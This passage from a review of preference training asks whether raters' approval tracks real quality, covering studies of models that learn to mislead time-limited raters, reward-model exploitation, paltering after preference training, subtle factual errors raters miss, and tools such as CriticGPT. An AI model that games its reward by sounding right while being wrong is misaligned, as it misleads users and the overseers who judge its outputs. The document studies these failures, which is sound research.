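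Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the reading experiment, which they had planned to build on. Their trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The supervised model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose "B" 88.5% of the time.

This happened because the published code cut the passages so short during training that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model being trained therefore usually could not work out the right answer. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could not recognize the right answer either. As a result, the training mostly rewarded arguments that sounded good.

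Chandna and colleagues then fixed these problems and repeated the training for the general reward model. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They concluded that the model was no longer exploiting the reward model, because its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. This test is narrow, because a model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate, roughly as Wen and colleagues had reported. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so they don't know whether either model would have misled raters.

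Wen and colleagues replied in an earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that they had hidden the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also said that shortening inputs is common when computing power is limited. The first point is partly convincing, because three minutes isn't enough to read the passage. But a rater can at least search the passage for evidence, and the original paper describes the training as standard without mentioning either restriction.

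The programming experiment has milder versions of these problems. Its code cut off the end of about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to follow. Chandna and colleagues did not fix and repeat this experiment, so its result is uncertain, though more reliable than the reading result.

The human study remains good evidence that people with limited time approve many more wrong outputs once a model has learned to sound right. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary preference training produces such a model, because the reading setup gave the model little room to improve honestly. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

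*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some independent evidence that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. After preference training, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On a set of tasks called Marketplace, the same training led to more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). A vague answer isn't necessarily wrong, however. No one seems to have published a repeat of Wen and colleagues' human study with models from 2026.

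### Convincing references and subtle errors

WebGPT's raters could check claims against quoted sources, which should have made them harder to mislead. They preferred the model's answers to the demonstrators' slightly more than half the time, and judged the two to be about equally accurate. Nakano and colleagues also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

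WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it gave the sensible answer that you might cut yourself. But when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, its answer was that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

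This doesn't overturn the earlier win, because the questions were different in kind from those WebGPT had trained on and the researchers cut its answers to 50 tokens. But it shows that a model can beat people in raters' comparisons on one set of questions and be less truthful than people on another. Nakano and colleagues thought WebGPT probably also made fewer plausible-sounding false statements than GPT-3 on WebGPT's usual questions. They didn't test this directly because raters found subtle false statements hard to spot.

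Raters agree more about whether a source supports a claim than about whether the claim is true. But Nakano and colleagues warn that judging answers by whether their sources support them rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references give an unfair picture of the evidence. They saw an early sign of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. Citations also make an answer look more authoritative, so readers may trust its mistakes more.

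Bai and colleagues give an example of errors that a rater would probably miss. Asked for the origin of the word "gaol", an old spelling of "jail", their assistant traced it to Old French "gaolie" and Medieval Latin "gaolium", and added that people still sometimes use it for low-security prisons. A freelance writer answering the same question gave the sources as "gayole" and "gabiola", and said that the spelling survives in some legal documents. The researchers say the model's answer contains subtle mistakes that most readers couldn't detect without a reference book.

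An error in another of the assistant's replies is much easier to catch. The model corrected a short text about a shopping trip well, but its description of the changes was inaccurate. For instance, the description listed a fix for a confusion between "shop" and "shoppe", though "shoppe" appears nowhere in the original. A careful rater could find the error by comparing the two short texts.

Bai and colleagues conclude that human feedback stops penalizing errors properly once the errors are subtle enough. They therefore doubt that human feedback is the right way to train models to be honest, or to do anything else for which human judgment isn't the best source of information.

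### Research ideas before and after people tried them

Better-qualified judges with more time may still lack the information they need. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers who study language processing to write one research idea each, and 79 to review ideas. Some did both. The ideas were about prompting, which means changing the instructions a language model receives to get better results.

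The writers had 10 days and spent an average of 5.5 hours on their ideas. They earned $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. Most came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers were therefore comparing the model's ideas with typical expert ideas, not the experts' best.

The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which read related papers and then generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic. Only about 200 per topic were distinct. The model compared these in pairs in a kind of tournament, and the researchers took the winners. This is close to best-of-n sampling with a language model as the judge.

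To hide which ideas were human, the researchers matched the topics, gave everyone the same template, and had a language model rewrite every proposal in one style. In a small test, experts then identified the AI ideas 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This difference was statistically significant in all three tests. The AI ideas' lead in overall score was much smaller, 4.85 against 4.68, and could easily have been due to chance. That lead grew to 5.34 against 4.68 when one of the researchers picked the best AI ideas by hand.

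There were already signs that these scores might not predict success. An idea's overall score correlated at 0.85 with how exciting reviewers found it, but at only 0.10 with how feasible they found it. Reviewers also agreed only 56% of the time about which ideas were among the best and which among the worst, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at a major AI conference agreed 72% of the time.

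Si and colleagues had planned a second study to find out what happened when people carried out the ideas. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers each received an idea at random, written by either an expert or the model, and turned it into a finished project. Reviewers then scored the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes from the original scores:

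| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. On effectiveness, the AI ideas led by 6.00 to 4.83 as proposals but trailed by 4.13 to 4.78 as finished projects. The human ideas also scored higher on many of the other measures. The final difference in effectiveness wasn't statistically significant when the researchers counted each idea once, so the evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead is stronger than the evidence that they were worse.

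Chance probably accounts for part of the drop. In the full 2024 study, the AI ideas led on expected effectiveness by only 0.34 points, but among the ideas that people carried out, the AI ideas started with a lead of 1.17. If the reviewers overrated some of those AI ideas by chance, a second set of reviews would tend to lower the scores even if nobody had run an experiment. A return to the full study's lead of 0.34 would explain a little under half of the total swing of 1.82 points, but it would not explain why the human ideas finished ahead.

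The rest probably has more to do with the information the reviewers had. The first group had to guess whether a proposed method would work, while the second group had experimental results. More training in reviewing might have improved those guesses, but reviewers still couldn't have known the results from the proposals alone.

The ideas came from a 2024 model, so the study provides little evidence about the quality of current models' ideas. It also didn't test the effect of preference training. It is still useful because it shows how experts' ratings can mislead even when the blinding is good, each review takes about half an hour, and the ideas aren't tailored to those particular reviewers.

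### Where a win rate can stand for quality

A high win rate is good evidence of quality when raters have the information they need and enough time to use it. Short summaries of short posts meet this condition fairly well. So do tasks where success depends mostly on readers' reactions, such as explaining something clearly or choosing a suitable tone, as long as the raters resemble the intended readers.

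For long documents, complex programs, unfamiliar facts and untested plans, a win rate mainly shows that the outputs are convincing. They may also be better, but somebody has to check them to find out. How much a win rate shows about quality depends more on whether raters can do that checking than on the subject. The students who approved faulty programs would have rejected them if they could have run the official tests.

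Raters' reliability also depends on how much the model has been optimized for their approval. They may judge a supervised model's outputs fairly reliably, then do much worse after reinforcement learning, even if they largely agree with one another. Researchers can check for this by including some tasks with known answers and measuring how often raters approve wrong outputs before and after training.

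These experiments give little support to the judging claim, because most of what raters missed was errors. The closest thing to a merit they missed was in Wen and colleagues' control, where the models became more accurate but raters' approval hardly rose. Those models learned from answer keys and program tests, not from raters' choices.

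## Can the trained model come to judge better than its raters?

A reward model learns what people want from raters' choices, some of which are mistakes. It can still become a more reliable judge than the raters, as long as most of their mistakes are random. Other raters don't tend to share random mistakes, so these largely cancel out over many judgments. Averaging doesn't remove shared mistakes, which most raters make in the same direction.

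### How much averaging helps

Stiennon and colleagues measured the benefit of averaging on comparisons that several raters had judged. A single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If the raters' disagreements with the researchers had been independent and equally likely on every pair, the majority would have done better still:

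$$0.72^3 + 3 \times 0.72^2 \times 0.28 \approx 0.81$$

The actual gain was 5 points instead of 9. Shared errors may explain some of the shortfall, and so may hard pairs, because three people who are guessing do no better than one. The researchers' own inconsistency also limits how often anyone could agree with them.

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows a larger shortfall on a task with known answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check whether 1,918 sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. The majority was right 80.6% of the time, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. So on many sentences, most raters were either guessing or making the same mistake.

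OpenAI usually paid for only one judgment per Reddit comparison so that it could collect more comparisons. This left the reward model to do most of the averaging across raters. It fit one scoring rule to tens of thousands of choices by many people, and the rule could not capture a tired rater's slips because they follow no pattern in the text. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters who agreed with them least did not improve the reward model. Choices that raters had marked as uncertain were less useful than confident ones, but still worth including.

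The resulting reward model was about as reliable as one rater. In the test of small edits, it recognized improvements almost as often as people did. On news summaries, which it had not been trained to judge, it agreed with raters on 66.5% of comparisons, while raters agreed with one another on 66.9%. If the reward model had removed all the random error, it should have agreed with raters more often than they agreed with one another, because only the rater's judgment would have been noisy.

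These tests compared judgments with those of other raters or the researchers. A reward model that beat every individual rater would be better than any of them at predicting what the group prefers. That would support a weak form of the claim that the model can judge better than its raters, in which an output has merits that one rater might overlook but a panel would notice.

### What averaging leaves in place

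In this version of the best-of-$n$ example, quality is again normally distributed and the model's texts are exactly as good as the references, so a perfect judge's choice wins $n/(n+1)$ of its comparisons. Each text also has a feature, such as a confident tone, that varies as much as quality and is unrelated to it. Every rater likes the feature and scores a text by adding it to quality, so averaging the scores of a thousand raters gives the same result as asking one.

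The rated win rate is still $n/(n+1)$, because the reference and the model's texts are draws from the same distribution of scores. The true win rate is lower. Let $M$ be the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The chosen text's score is then $\sqrt{2}M$, of which half on average is quality, and the chance that the text is really better than the reference is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{M}{\sqrt{3}}\right)\right] = \int \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{3}}\right) n\,\varphi(m)\,\Phi(m)^{n-1}\,dm$$

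The true win rate comes to about 71% for the best of 4 and 90% for the best of 64, while the rated win rates are 80% and 98%. The model has still improved a great deal, because a high score reflects quality as well as the feature. But raters judge that the best of 64 loses about one comparison in 65, when it really loses about one in ten.

The error does more damage if the feature makes texts worse. Suppose raters still add one point for each unit of the feature, but each unit actually takes away $c$ points of quality. The correlation between a text's score and its true quality is then

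$$\rho = \frac{1-c}{\sqrt{2(1+c^2)}}$$

and the true win rate is the average of $\Phi\big(\rho M/\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\big)$. The table shows the results. The rated win rates are 80% and 98% in every row.

| Effect of one unit of the feature on quality | True win rate, best of 4 | True win rate, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 90% |
| Lowers it by half a point | 59% | 70% |
| Lowers it by one point | 50% | 50% |
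| Lowers it by two points | 41% | 30% |

If the harm equals the credit that raters give, selection doesn't improve the model. If the harm is greater, choosing from more texts makes the model worse even though its rated win rate keeps rising.

Measuring agreement among raters would not reveal the problem. When the feature is harmless, each rater picks the better of two texts 75% of the time, and all raters agree on every pair. If the same amount of error were random, each rater would still be right 75% of the time, but two raters would agree on only 67% of pairs. Averaging the judgments of nine raters with random errors would raise the true win rate of the best of 4 from 71% to 78%, close to the 80% a perfect judge would achieve.

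A preference shared by only some raters can survive averaging. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose distressing work may lead them to favor emotionally reassuring answers. Suppose a fifth of all choices come from raters in this state, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the reassuring answer. A reassuring answer that would otherwise have won half its comparisons now wins 53%, however many raters there are. A reward model that fits these choices exactly will score it about 0.12 points above its rival.

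Reinforcement learning can then magnify this small advantage. If training reached its theoretical optimum, the odds of writing the reassuring answer instead of its rival would rise by a factor of $\exp(0.12/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in OpenAI's larger Reddit run, the factor is about 11. Real training may stop well short of that optimum. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no measurements showing that distress changes raters' choices this way, and they present the idea as a hypothesis to test. But the calculation applies to any preference that enough raters share.

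### Stronger models taught by weaker ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested directly whether a learner can outdo a flawed teacher. The researchers, at OpenAI, used a small language model in place of human raters. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

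$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Here each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model trained on correct labels.

The students consistently beat their teachers. On 22 standard language tasks, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. But on the task closest to preference training, predicting the choices of ChatGPT's raters, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. If a teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 70%, recovering 10% of the gap would bring the student to 61%.

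Burns and colleagues improved this result by first training the student to predict the text of the answers in the comparison data, without labels showing which ones raters had preferred. This raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. They reached 30% to 40% by also stopping training at the best moment, but they found that moment using the correct labels, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability.

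Their experiments with artificial errors help explain when a student can surpass its teacher. On a set of science questions, the researchers flipped correct labels at random to match the accuracy of a weak teacher. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. The researchers then used teachers whose mistakes the students could reproduce exactly, and the students hardly improved on them. In the most extreme test, they added the teacher's verdict to each question, followed by "What do you think?" The students recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

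This is discouraging for shared human errors, because a language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and is probably good at predicting what people will get wrong. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human raters more easily than their students imitated small models, so their results could be too optimistic. The labels treated as correct in the ChatGPT task were also human choices. A student that recovered the whole gap would therefore predict raters' choices as well as if it had been trained on them directly, which is still some way from judging better than the raters do.

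Students' gains over their teachers can also shrink or disappear on data from other collections. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from much smaller ones and tested them on several public collections of comparisons. One student, trained on Anthropic's comparisons about harmlessness, beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on new examples from the same collection but by only 0.52 on another collection about harmlessness. Another student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap between its teacher and the ceiling on its own collection, but that percentage means little because the two were almost level. It did slightly worse than its teacher on Anthropic's comparisons.

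Le and colleagues got better results by penalizing the student when its internal representations moved too far from those it had learned in pretraining. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods. One student trained this way still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset. A reward model that seems to judge better than its teacher may have learned patterns specific to one dataset.

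### Training without the raters' choices

If raters' mistakes hold a capable model back, leaving out their choices might help. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models on labels that the models had produced themselves. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels $D$ that makes this score as high as possible:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labeled examples}) - I(D)$$

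Here $P$ is the probability the pretrained model gives label $y_i$ for example $x_i$ after seeing the other labeled examples, $\alpha$ is a weight, and $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as calling answer A better than B and B better than A. The method starts with a few random labels, often eight, and adds or revises one at a time. The score is high when the labels all fit a single idea that the model can infer from them, such as whether an answer is correct.

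Two models judged which answer in each pair from a set called Alpaca was more helpful and harmless, with the majority view of four raters counted as correct. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on its own labels was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for one trained on choices by individual raters. The difference is small, but it suggests that the model already had a better idea of what a group of people would prefer than it could learn from their individual votes.

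A second task, which had a factual answer, was to pick the man's blog post from a pair, one by a man and one by a woman. Five people were right 60% of the time. The model trained on its own labels and a model trained on correct labels were both right about 80% of the time. The model could clearly recognize something that people mostly cannot. But this ability came from pretraining, and training on examples labeled by people did not bring it out fully. Only 53.8% of those labels were right, when guessing would get 50%.

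Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They compared it with one whose reward model had learned from Anthropic's high-quality human labels. The two did equally well on average, but the first did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model instead of people, so they are weaker evidence about what users would prefer.

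The method can't discover a preference that the model has no reason to expect. The researchers invented a person who likes any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. Its judgments matched this person's choices no more often than chance. Someone has to tell the model about a preference like this, and comparisons are one way to do it.

The method can also pick out the wrong feature of the data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested several related methods on data with distracting features. When models had to classify political statements as true or false, most methods picked up the statements' political leaning instead. Performance also fell when models had to find the right solution to a math problem and the prompt mentioned that someone agreed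 with one of the solutions, because the solution that person agreed with was right only half the time.

Canavan and colleagues also tried training on easy questions with known answers, hoping the skill would carry over to hard ones. No method worked reliably, and combining methods helped only partly. They did not run the full search that Wen and colleagues had used, but they included a method that needs less computation and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work. Removing human labels therefore removes one source of shared error, but whatever feature is most prominent in the model can become another.

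### Giving raters better tools

Researchers can also try to improve the raters' judgment. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code. Because raters might not understand the code well enough to tell good criticism from bad, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each one. A rater who knew about the bug could then easily see which criticism had found it. The researchers trained CriticGPT on these ratings using the usual combination of a reward model and reinforcement learning.

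Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of the altered programs to human reviewers' critiques more than 80% of the time. For errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. Those errors were probably easier for human reviewers to find, because people had already caught them once. CriticGPT also found far more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

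McAleese and colleagues expected that some people could review code better than CriticGPT, and noted that the contractors they tested wrote few comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. But these contractors came from the group whose judgments had trained ChatGPT, so they are the right people to test to learn what its raters could miss. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

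Other reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone. These assisted reviewers caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones, which suggests they contributed mainly by filtering out false alarms. These results concern the quality of the reviews, and showing that training on assisted raters' choices produces a model that programs better would take another experiment.

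Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that searched the web. It judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence cutoff that worked best on the same sentences.

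Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the human raters saw only the search results and quotations that the AI had found and reached their own conclusions. Raters who also saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence tended to trust it too much. Giving every rater the same verdict can also turn one mistake by the AI into an error that all of them share.

Even this help stopped working as raters gained practice, and help that pushed them toward a verdict became harmful. A tool that improves new raters' judgment may therefore need to change or be removed as they get better at the task.

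### Better by whose standard?

These experiments defined the right answer differently. For the blog posts it was a fact about the writer, for Alpaca it was the majority view of four people, and for the Reddit summaries it was often the researchers' own opinion. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely make clear what role raters' judgments are supposed to play, and distinguishes three possible roles.

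Under what Coyne calls the extension model, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. Raters should choose as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. OpenAI's Reddit experiment largely worked this way, since the researchers defined quality by their own judgment and kept the raters who agreed with them. By this standard, a reward model judges better than its raters if it matches the designers' verdicts more often than the raters do. Checking the raters against the designers will expose some of the errors that raters share, but not those the designers also make.

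Under the evidence model, a rater's choice is information about something the designers may not know, either a fact, such as whether a medical answer is correct, or what people in some community think. Knowledgeable raters are best for establishing facts, and a representative sample is best for learning what a community thinks. Designers also need to handle disagreement differently in the two cases. If three of four raters call a statement false, a majority vote is a sensible way to estimate the truth, but when the same share find a joke offensive, it may be worth recording that opinion is divided.

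Under the authority model, raters decide how the system should behave, as a small legislature would. Coyne thinks a representative group could have this authority if the developer agrees to grant it, but a single rater could not. A model can predict such a group's decision but can't correct it, because the group's decision determines what the right behavior is. High agreement between raters isn't a sign of success here, because a group that represents a divided public should disagree.

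These distinctions affect what counts as a shared error. In the best-of-n example, the feature that every rater liked had nothing to do with quality. If that feature is a warm tone, and the raters resemble the people who will read the texts, then warmth is arguably part of quality, which would make the true win rate the full 80%. If the feature is invented statistics, the raters are mistaken however many of them agree. Length could be part of quality or a shared error, depending on whether readers would still want the longer summary after reading a hundred of them.

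Moral questions are harder to classify. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports that a reward model trained without human labels matched the test's answers on about 71.3% to 75.4% of moral judgments, almost as often as one trained on human labels. Whether that makes it a good moral judge depends on whose answers they were and whether those people were entitled to settle the matter.

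The same problem arises with literary passages, where trained writers and general readers chose differently. A reward model fitted to both groups would learn a compromise that might please neither. More data would make it better at predicting the average vote but would not show which group to follow.

Coyne recommends dividing a judgment into parts and choosing raters for each. For a medical answer, doctors could check the facts while patients decide whether the explanation is clear. OpenAI's raters instead gave one overall verdict on each pair of Reddit summaries. When four of seven preferred the less accurate summary of the post about the wedding dress, their votes alone could not show whether they had missed the inaccuracy or accepted it for the sake of a fuller summary.
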